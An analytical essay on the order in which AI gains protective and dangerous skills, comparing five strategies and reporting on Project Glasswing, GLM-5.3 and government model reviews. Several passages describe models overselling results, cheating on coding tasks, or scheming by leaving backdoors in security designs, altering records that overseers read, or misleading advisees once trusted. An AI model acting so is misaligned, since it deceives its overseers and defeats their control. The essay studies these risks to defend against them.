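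Practice would not solve the problem either, because no developer can let an AI fail a thousand times at destroying the world's processors. The AI would have to learn on safer tasks, and people would have to hope that its good behaviour carried over to the dangerous task along with its skill.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply similar reasoning to alignment research in their book. They argue that an AI about as clever as people could not solve the alignment problem, and that one clever enough to solve it would be too dangerous to trust. If they are right, a favourable order is impossible, because AI could not master alignment research before it had the dangerous skills. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* quotes this passage and disputes it.

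One reply, from Carlsmith, is that many modest improvements, made by many people and AI systems, could add up to enough protection without any single decisive act. Better security could stop thieves from copying a model, better monitoring could expose a secret data centre, and better alignment methods could make safe AI cheap enough for everyone to build. No AI involved would need the power to destroy every processor. But together these measures have to reach every developer who could build a dangerous model, and the most reckless developers are the least likely to cooperate.

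*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* gives another reply, that alignment may need more research rather than cleverer researchers. Ten thousand AI researchers working at ten times human speed would do 100,000 researcher-years of work in a year. They could also approach superintelligence in steps instead of aligning it directly. AI that people trusted with 12-month research tasks could train AI for 24-month tasks, and so on. The weaker AI could grade the stronger one's work if it had information the stronger one lacked. For example, it could ask for forecasts of past events and keep the outcomes hidden.

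Readers objected that this assumes the first AI in the chain is already trustworthy, which is the hard part. One pointed out that Claude still cheated on hour-long programming tasks. Errors could also build up along the chain. If each step had a 95% chance of preserving alignment, ten steps would succeed only about 60% of the time. The odds are better if later AIs can find and correct earlier mistakes. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* calls this hope a "Basin of Good Deference". The paper expresses fair confidence that something like this basin exists, but much less about how hard it would be to reach.

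The evidence from 2026 counts against the broad claim that useful AI must be dangerous. One Claude model trained a stronger one almost as well as Anthropic did, though neither seems close to being able to take power. AI has also solved a Millennium Prize problem, so it can outdo the best people in one field and still lack other skills. But Yudkowsky's claim is about decisive work, such as solving alignment or giving someone a way to stop every reckless developer, and AI has not yet done either.

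### AI for alignment research

Using AI for alignment research works only if AI becomes good at it before capabilities research gets too fast and before AI could take power. Carlsmith argues that people should aim to build AI that can safely do every part of alignment research at least as well as the top human experts, rather than aim directly for an aligned superintelligence. He reasons that people who could build an aligned superintelligence unaided could also build this AI researcher, which would then help them build the superintelligence.

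How good this AI must be at strategy depends on what people hand over to it. Redwood Research considers giving AI almost every decision, including when to build a more capable model. The AI would then have to be good at research, strategy and judging arguments that nobody can test. Redwood recommends handing over to models only slightly above the minimum capability for the job, because more capable ones are harder to check and more likely to scheme. If AI masters research before strategy, people could keep making the strategic decisions for a while, but would eventually be too slow.

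The developer also needs a lead over its rivals after the handover. Suppose its AI needs two months of capabilities research to become strong enough to deal with rival projects, and two months of safety research to remain trustworthy. If both kinds of research compete for the same chips, they take four months in total, so a developer with a three-month lead is a month short. The AI might gain the missing month by negotiating with the rivals. Redwood guesses that AIs that started out trustworthy and competent enough would have more than a 90% chance of managing the risks with a lead of about a month. That guess doesn't account for how hard it is to build AIs that start out this way.

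AI already does well on alignment problems with clear scores, but it lacks the judgement this strategy needs most. It is also probably speeding up capabilities research more than alignment research.

### Securing computers, including the AI companies' own

AI can protect computer systems in general only if their owners install its fixes before attackers have equally good AI. AI companies' own systems matter most, because stealing a frontier model eliminates its developer's lead. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) adds that strong security would make it easier for companies to agree not to race, and harder for a rogue model to copy itself to outside computers.

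AI companies control their own computers and can install many repairs within days, so they should be well ahead of criminals who use open-weight models. A hostile government may have much better models than those. A company has no head start against its own newest model, so it has to secure its systems with the previous model before it runs the new one. It could ask the new model to design the security, but a scheming model might leave itself a way out.

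A sudden jump in ability could defeat this plan. A company that had tested a network like AISI's Zero Energy only with GPT-5.6 Sol would have thought the network was safe until GPT-6 Astra came out. One possible answer is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what its designers specified. Carlsmith notes that if AI could do this for enough code, it could radically improve security everywhere. Being cleverer would then help an attacker much less, though a proof can't stop someone from leaving a password exposed.

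AI has made repairs far faster, which favours this strategy for companies that install them quickly. But basic mistakes still let models into real systems.

### Advice, negotiation and agreements

AI could help companies or governments agree to slow down, but only if it does so before progress becomes too fast for them to negotiate. This may not take a very capable AI. Suppose one company would pause for up to nine months if its rival did the same, and the rival would pause for up to five. Neither wants to reveal its limit, because the other might see that as weakness. Both could tell their limits to a trusted AI, which would report only that they could agree on five months.

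Forethought also suggests that rivals who trusted the same AI forecaster might come to agree about the risks, and that AI inspectors could check a data centre for treaty violations without leaking its secrets, so each side could accept inspection by the other.

Forethought warns that the same tools could help a small group gain and keep power, and that tools for making binding commitments could start a race to extort others with credible threats. An AI adviser that is more persuasive than wise could talk officials into a bad treaty. If one side has a better AI negotiator, the other may accept worse terms without noticing, as seems to have happened in Anthropic's office market.

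AI is already good at forecasting and at bargaining between two parties, so parts of this strategy could start now. But no one has tested whether AI can help many countries reach an agreement they will keep, and governments may take years to approve whatever it proposes.

### Relying on human judgement

People can oversee AI only if they learn to check its work before the work becomes too complicated to follow, or before AI gets good at talking them out of their doubts. Suppose ten of the AI reports a reviewer reads each month hide a serious problem, and the reviewer catches nine of them. If more persuasive writing means the reviewer catches only six, four problems get through instead of one, even though the AI has made no more mistakes.

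Models do not have to scheme for this to happen. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't. They do this mostly on long or difficult tasks, where people most need an honest account. The evidence is largely the author's personal experience, but Epoch AI's models exaggerated their results in similar ways.

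AI can also help people check other AI. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research says that basic methods of this kind have worked better than he expected, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. These methods are weaker if the checker has the same blind spots as the AI it checks.

Present evidence suggests that AI became persuasive before its work could be reliably checked, which is the wrong order for this strategy. Overseers could partly protect themselves by rerunning an AI's tests before reading its account of them.

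### Slowing or pausing development

Slowing AI development requires less help from AI than the other strategies do. Governments or companies have to act before automated research makes AI progress too fast to control, or so cheap that anyone can continue it in secret.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. It would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips to check that members complied, and ban research that advances towards superintelligence. The research ban matters because better software would undermine a fixed limit on computing power. If software improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of ability every three months, a training run at the limit could achieve after one year what originally required 16 times as much computing power, and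 after two years what required 256 times as much.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario that recommends a plan, whereas the group's earlier *AI 2027* was a prediction. In the new scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The plan would also require AI companies to be more open and spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Even with this delay, the economy would roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

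The length of the pause depends on when AI masters alignment research. If solving alignment would take 30 years at today's pace, a tenfold speed-up would cut that to three years, but a twofold speed-up only to 15. Very few governments could keep to an agreement for 15 years. Carlsmith describes an even more demanding view held by MIRI's leaders in early 2024, that people should leave alignment alone until they had found ways to enhance human intelligence.

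Yudkowsky warns that even a pause by every major developer would only postpone the danger unless hardware and software progress both stop worldwide. The chance to act early is also shrinking as AI speeds up its own development. The two plans for a pause are still proposals.

### The five strategies compared

| Strategy | Order it needs | What breaks it | Present evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for alignment research | Alignment research before runaway capabilities research and the skills to take power | Errors nobody notices, sabotage, too small a lead | Mixed: good at scored problems, poor at judgement |
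| AI for securing computers | Installed repairs before equal attackers; secure AI companies before the next model | Slow installation, sudden jumps in ability | Good for quick installers, bad for slow ones |
| AI advice and negotiation | Useful advice and inspection before the race is too fast | Distrust, manipulation, slow approval | Promising for forecasts and two-party deals, untested for treaties |
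| Human judgement | Reliable checking before strong persuasion | Convincing but wrong reports | Unfavourable |
| Slowing or pausing | Agreement before fast, cheap automated research | Secret projects, better software, loss of political will | Possible, but getting harder |

### Persuasion early, alignment research late

Suppose AI can out-argue almost anyone in year 1, speeds up capabilities research tenfold in year 3, and develops good judgement about alignment only in year 5. Using AI for alignment research would then fail between years 3 and 5, when people need it most. AI could run thousands of useful experiments in that period, but the developer could not rely on it to judge whether the next model was safe.

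Human judgement would have to fill the gap, and it would be weak because people would be weighing arguments they could not test, written by an AI better at arguing than they were. A company eager to release a model could have AI write the case that the model was safe, and the board might approve it because it was well written.

Persuasion would do less harm to computer security, because a test attack works or fails regardless of what anyone says about it. An AI could still talk an employee into giving away a password, though. The effect on agreements is harder to predict, because a persuasive AI could help a mediator win over two governments or help a company talk them out of a deal. Officials who discuss policy with an AI adviser every day would probably be more exposed to persuasion than the voters in the covert chatbot experiment.

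A slowdown would be especially valuable in this order. If governments held back capabilities research from year 3 to year 5, alignment research could catch up. They would have to agree on the slowdown early, while they could still judge the arguments for themselves.

### Attack skills before installed defences

Now suppose AI can break into most networks in year 1, but hospitals and power plants don't finish installing security fixes until year 3. The plan to secure computer systems in general has failed, which weakens other strategies too. If thieves copy a frontier model, its developer loses the lead it was counting on to do safety research. The developer that was one month short with a three-month lead would be four months short with no lead.

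Agreements between governments also become harder, because each may suspect the other of having stolen models, and hackers could tamper with the equipment that inspectors rely on. Keeping track of AI chips would still help, because thieves need large numbers of them to run many copies of a stolen model or train a better one. Human oversight becomes less reliable if a scheming model can break into its developer's systems and alter the records that overseers read.

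Slowing AI development could give defenders more time, depending on which models the slowdown covers. If attackers had to wait 16 months for an equally good model, instead of four as in the earlier example, the hospital would install its repair 11 months early instead of one month late, and the power plant would be three months late instead of 15. This would require holding back open-weight models while defenders kept using the best existing ones. If only the leading companies paused, open-weight models would still catch up four months later, though no newer models would be finding new flaws in the meantime.

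Using AI for alignment research could still work well in this order if the AI's developers had secured their own systems first. They can do this much faster than power plant owners can.

### Strategic advice before strategic autonomy

In the third order, AI gives excellent forecasts and advice but can't reliably carry out a long plan. This order favours a long period in which people benefit from AI's strategic skill before AI can use it to seize power. Today's models partly fit this order, since they seem much better at forecasting than at revising a failing plan.

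Agreements gain the most from AI advice. An AI could advise a government on which terms its rival would accept and when a pause would do the most good, and officials would still decide what to sign. Human oversight gains too, because a person has to act on each recommendation and can refuse. Alignment researchers could get better advice on which projects to fund, though they would struggle to check it. Computer security would benefit mainly from advice on which systems to repair first.

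A full handover to AI would have to wait until the AI could manage the strategy. Waiting would be a disadvantage if a less careful rival handed over anyway and moved faster. Companies might then give their own AI more independence than it could handle.

This order may not last long. Acting differs from advising partly because it requires carrying out long tasks. If running a strategy alone meant completing tasks that take a working year, about 2,000 hours, the best models' 40-hour horizon on software tasks would have to double 5.6 times, which would take 20 months at the current pace. It could take longer, because a strategist also has to deal with rivals.

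Persuasion could end the benefit sooner, because an AI that can talk people into carrying out its plan does not need to carry it out itself. A scheming adviser could earn its users' trust with a year of accurate advice, then mislead them on the one decision that mattered to it. Users would be safer if they compared its advice with a different model's and kept the right to reject the advice.

### What holds up in all three orders

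Securing the AI companies' own systems is worthwhile in all three orders. It protects the developer's lead when alignment research is late, limits theft when attackers are ahead, and makes it harder for an AI adviser to become independent without permission. Alignment experiments with measurable results also help in all three orders, as long as nobody mistakes a good score for proof that a model is safe. A company can do both without waiting for its competitors or for governments.

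Slowing down also helps in all three, because it leaves more time to develop whichever protective skill is late. But it depends on political agreement, which persuasion and hacking could undermine. Advice and negotiation are most useful when they come early enough to help secure that agreement.

Relying on human judgement alone is risky, because it fails if AI masters persuasion early, and AI has already mastered it in text. A full handover to AI is riskier still. It requires alignment research, strategy and computer security all to be good enough in time, so a delay in any one could make the handover fail.

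## Can the order be changed on purpose?

People can probably bring a useful AI skill forward by months, or by longer if companies have little reason to develop it themselves. They can also give defenders a new model before anyone else gets it, as Anthropic tried with computer security in 2026. Defenders found flaws far faster than before, but most of the flaws that outsiders can track are still unfixed.

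### From Bostrom to defensive acceleration

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Nick Bostrom argued that nobody can reliably ban a technology that is feasible and very profitable. An imperfect ban may be enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, because a little smuggling does little harm, but it would not be enough for a machine that copies itself in the wild, because one escape could be fatal.

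Bostrom thought people had more influence over the order in which technologies arrive. He used the term "differential technological development" for delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. For example, governments could promote vaccines, sensors and protective clothing while trying to hold back biological weapons. He thought an advance that helps attack and defence equally doesn't improve security unless a responsible country makes it.

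Bostrom also wanted superintelligence to come before advanced nanotechnology. A superintelligence could help build defences against dangerous nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safe. He treated AI as a single technology that arrives at one time. If its skills arrive at different times, people can also ask which skills should come first.

Defensive acceleration, or "def/acc", focuses on speeding up protective technologies of every kind, which is one half of Bostrom's idea. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a similar idea called "d/acc", which favours decentralised technologies, which no single government or company controls, as well as protective ones. Vaintrob, a researcher at Forethought, aims more narrowly to speed up the uses of AI that would do most to prevent an existential catastrophe.

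### Forethought's levers

*AI Tools for Existential Security*, Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt's Forethought paper on protective uses of AI, sets out several ways to change the order in which AI masters these skills.

Models learn a skill faster if developers have good examples and a reliable way to score attempts. Researchers could save their working notes and conversations as well as their finished papers, so that later models can learn how research is done. They could also build a benchmark for negotiation tools, which would let models practise automatically and give developers something to compete on. Better scoring might help alignment research most, since unclear feedback is one of the main reasons Wehner expects it to lag. Researchers could, for instance, collect hundreds of safety tests, record which ones missed a dangerous behaviour, and use the collection to train models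 to design better tests.

People can also build a product before models are good enough to run it. A team might spend a year on the software, privacy protections and official approvals for an AI mediator, then plug in the first model that negotiates well enough. Otherwise, that work might not start until the model came out. Software written around one model may be useless with the next, but Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think it can still be worth building if it helps during a few critical months.

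As AI takes over research, progress in each field will depend more on its share of computing power. Forethought therefore suggests persuading company leaders and governments early on to reserve some of it for chosen work such as alignment research. Outsiders can only lobby for this, whereas they can build a benchmark themselves.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think the time gained may be only weeks or a few months where companies already want a product, but could be many months or even years where demand is weak or the use is hard to imagine. They argue that even a small gain could let a protective skill arrive before the danger it protects against.

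Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) explains why speeding up a technology is easier than slowing one down. Anyone can build a useful tool without asking permission, and only one group needs to succeed. Slowing down usually requires agreement, because if one company gives up a profitable line of research, another can take it over. It also provokes opposition from people who want the technology, while few people object to a better forecasting tool.

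This argument is stronger for building a skill than for using it. One team can build an AI that finds software flaws, but thousands of organisations have to install the fixes, and an AI mediator needs two governments willing to use it. Vaintrob shares this worry and suggests improving the systems people already use or building tools for particular decision-makers who want help.

### Giving defenders a model first

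A company can also affect the order by choosing who gets a new model first. Giving it to defenders first can put defence ahead even if the model is no better at defence than at attack, provided the head start is long enough.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would give Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing, instead of releasing it to the public. According to TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws*, the company limited the release because the model was so good at finding unknown flaws in widely used software. About 50 organisations got access, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation.

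Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Several partners said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the new group covered power, water and healthcare, which had few members in the first group. In October the company merged Glasswing with its programme for verified security professionals and created three levels of access, as Drew Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

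The head start may have lasted less than five months for the first partners and less than three for those who joined in June. The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and planned to publish its weights about two weeks later. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding known flaws, higher than Anthropic's Fable 5. These estimates of the head start assume that GLM-5.3 had roughly caught up with Mythos Preview, which one benchmark cannot establish.

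Under the installation times assumed earlier, five months is more than enough to install repairs on a phone, about enough for a hospital, and more than a year too short for a power plant. The industries that take longest to install repairs were among those that got access later.

Z.ai's security partners had only about two weeks with GLM-5.3 before the company published the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Anthropic said in May that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to repair. At that rate, Z.ai's partners had time to write a repair but hardly any to get it installed.

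### Many flaws, few visible repairs

Anthropic also searches open-source software for flaws itself and publishes the totals. The figures below come from its disclosure dashboard (2026) and run to 2 November. Anthropic reported some flaws directly to maintainers, the people who look after each program, without an outside check first.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
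| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Repaired | 629 |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is more critical, counting just 217 repairs, only 15 of them since early September. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) says the counts differ because Anthropic's records mark 217 flaws as fixed, while 629 covers every repair that Anthropic knows maintainers have released. It also points out that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws. Even 629 is only about one in eight of the flaws reported.

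Much of the delay comes from a shortage of people. Anthropic has confirmed flaws that it lacks the capacity to report, and some maintainers, many of them volunteers, have asked it to slow down. Businesses that own their code can move much faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's security product used the weaker Claude Opus 4.7 to repair more than 2,100 flaws, over three times the total on the open-source dashboard. Those flaws may have been less serious, but the comparison suggests that a head start most helps organisations that can repair their own software.

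Maintainers also lose time on mistaken reports. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, examined 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 described no vulnerability and six described real but minor ones (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). The outside firms confirmed 94% of the flaws they checked, but they checked only about a sixth of everything the models found.

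It is harder to judge whether Glasswing prevented attacks. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But early repairs would also keep that number low. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that the company was asking for trust while withholding details. Publishing details of an unrepaired flaw would help attackers, so some secrecy is unavoidable. This secrecy also hides part of the benefit, because outsiders cannot count the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly repaired in their own products.

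The time available to fix each software flaw is shrinking. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. Duplicates in Anthropic's records rose from two in early September to 1,670 in early November. From January 2027, the company will wait 30 days instead of 90 before publishing a serious flaw, and 45 days for other flaws. It will agree to longer deadlines for software that is hard to update, such as that in critical infrastructure.

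Better models can also find software flaws that earlier models could not. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, which is better at finding flaws, in November. Defenders may therefore need a new head start with each generation of models.

### Government access and its critics

A US executive order of 2 June 2026 calls for a voluntary framework under which the government can examine top models up to 30 days before release. CSIS supports this kind of review and wants it to focus on dangerous abilities, such as attacking computers or helping to build weapons, and on misaligned behaviour, such as a model copying itself to other servers.

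The framework soon looked less voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, until 1 July. The order suspended all access, including for any defenders using the models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

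The public cannot tell whether this has made anyone safer. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). Thirty days could be enough to learn what a model can do and warn some of the organisations at risk. But if preparing a repair takes a month, as assumed earlier, thirty days leaves no time to install it.

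Some critics think restricting access is pointless. A commentator in Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to prepare for a time when anyone can run one on a desktop computer. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that researchers could already find many of the same flaws without Mythos. By late June, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was beating Mythos 5 on key benchmarks.

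These objections count more against a permanent restriction than a temporary one. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have similar models within six to 12 months, and presented Glasswing as a way to use the time before then. The critics are right that one company cannot decide how long the others will take.

Companies could also use early access to help alignment research, by letting alignment researchers use each new model for a month before their capabilities researchers do. A company could do this alone, but its rivals would have a month to catch up. Glasswing provides little evidence of how much alignment researchers would achieve in that month.

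### Does the dangerous skill come too?

Speeding up a protective skill achieves little if the matching dangerous skill speeds up equally. This is a serious problem in computer security, where Anthropic says it is hard to build safeguards that block attackers without obstructing defenders.

GLM-5.3 is probably the best example of targeted effort improving one of the five skills. Z.ai trained it to find flaws by having it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. It has the same base model as GLM-5.2, released earlier that summer, so the gains came from further training, according to a summary of VentureBeat's *GLM-5.3 is here with advanced cyber capabilities*. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* says the progress was limited to a narrower set of skills and that Z.ai had not overtaken the leading American companies more broadly.

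The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Z.ai also trained the model on long coding tasks, and its announcement called the cyber skills "emergent", as noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) notes. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better coding. Measuring how much the cyber tasks added would require training a second copy without them.

GLM-5.3 supports the claim that effort can change a skill's place in the order, but it doesn't show that effort can put defence ahead of attack. Its skill at finding flaws is as useful to attackers as to defenders, and Z.ai made it available to both by publishing the weights. The training probably shortened the head start that Glasswing was meant to give defenders.

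Other skills may be easier to separate. Forethought argues that a better negotiation tool would have little effect on overall AI progress, apart from attracting some investment and drawing some talented people away from other AI work. Automated alignment research is a harder case because it shares methods with capabilities research. Suppose a project brings automated alignment research forward by eight months and dangerous models forward by two. Automated alignment research would arrive six months earlier relative to dangerous models, but governments would have two months less to prepare in other ways. Forethought accepts that this is a real drawback, and would go ahead only where the benefit is larger.

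### How much lead can a year of work buy?

Commercial competition could also cancel out an effort to change the order. If a product is profitable, companies may build it almost as soon as it becomes possible, and they may spend less on it when a charity spends more. Better AI could later do in weeks what took a team a year, or make the team's work obsolete.

Vaintrob's interviewer raised this doubt about cybersecurity, an industry so large that people worried about existential risk have little influence on it. Vaintrob replied that governments and biotechnology companies still spend too little on security, and that outsiders could help them adopt the best tools. Forethought argues more generally that markets may take a year or two to adjust, which may be long enough to matter. It recommends work that companies neglect or that AI will be slow to automate, such as collecting data from people.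 Good datasets are also likely to stay useful longer than software built around one model.

The value of early work depends on when someone else would have done it and when models will be good enough to use it:

gain = max(M, T₂) − max(M, T₁)

M is the month when models become good enough, T₁ is when the early team finishes its product, and T₂ is when companies would have finished one without the team's help. A negative result means no gain. In this invented example, the team takes 12 months.

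| What companies would do without the team | Gain if models are already good enough | Gain if models are good enough in month 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Start in month 6 and take 12 months | 6 months | None |
| Start in month 6 and take 3 months with AI's help | None | None |
| Start in month 36 and take 3 months with AI's help | 27 months | 15 months |

A year of work can therefore produce a lead of more than two years or no lead at all. The lead is greatest where companies would otherwise have waited longest, so work on treaty inspection gains more time than work on ordinary security software.

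Improving the model itself brings a skill forward by less time when AI progress is fast. Suppose better training data doubles the time horizon for a skill. If that horizon was already doubling every seven months, the data brings the skill forward by seven months. If it was doubling every 3.6 months, as METR's latest figure for software suggests, the same data brings the skill forward by only 3.6 months. At that pace, the data would have to make the horizon ten times as long to bring the skill forward by a full year.

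Delays that depend on people do not shrink in this way, so reducing them may be a better use of the year. Forethought lists this work as one of its levers, along with making tools easier to use and helping institutions prepare to adopt them. If a power company learned to install repairs every six months instead of every 18, it would gain a year of protection without any improvement in AI.
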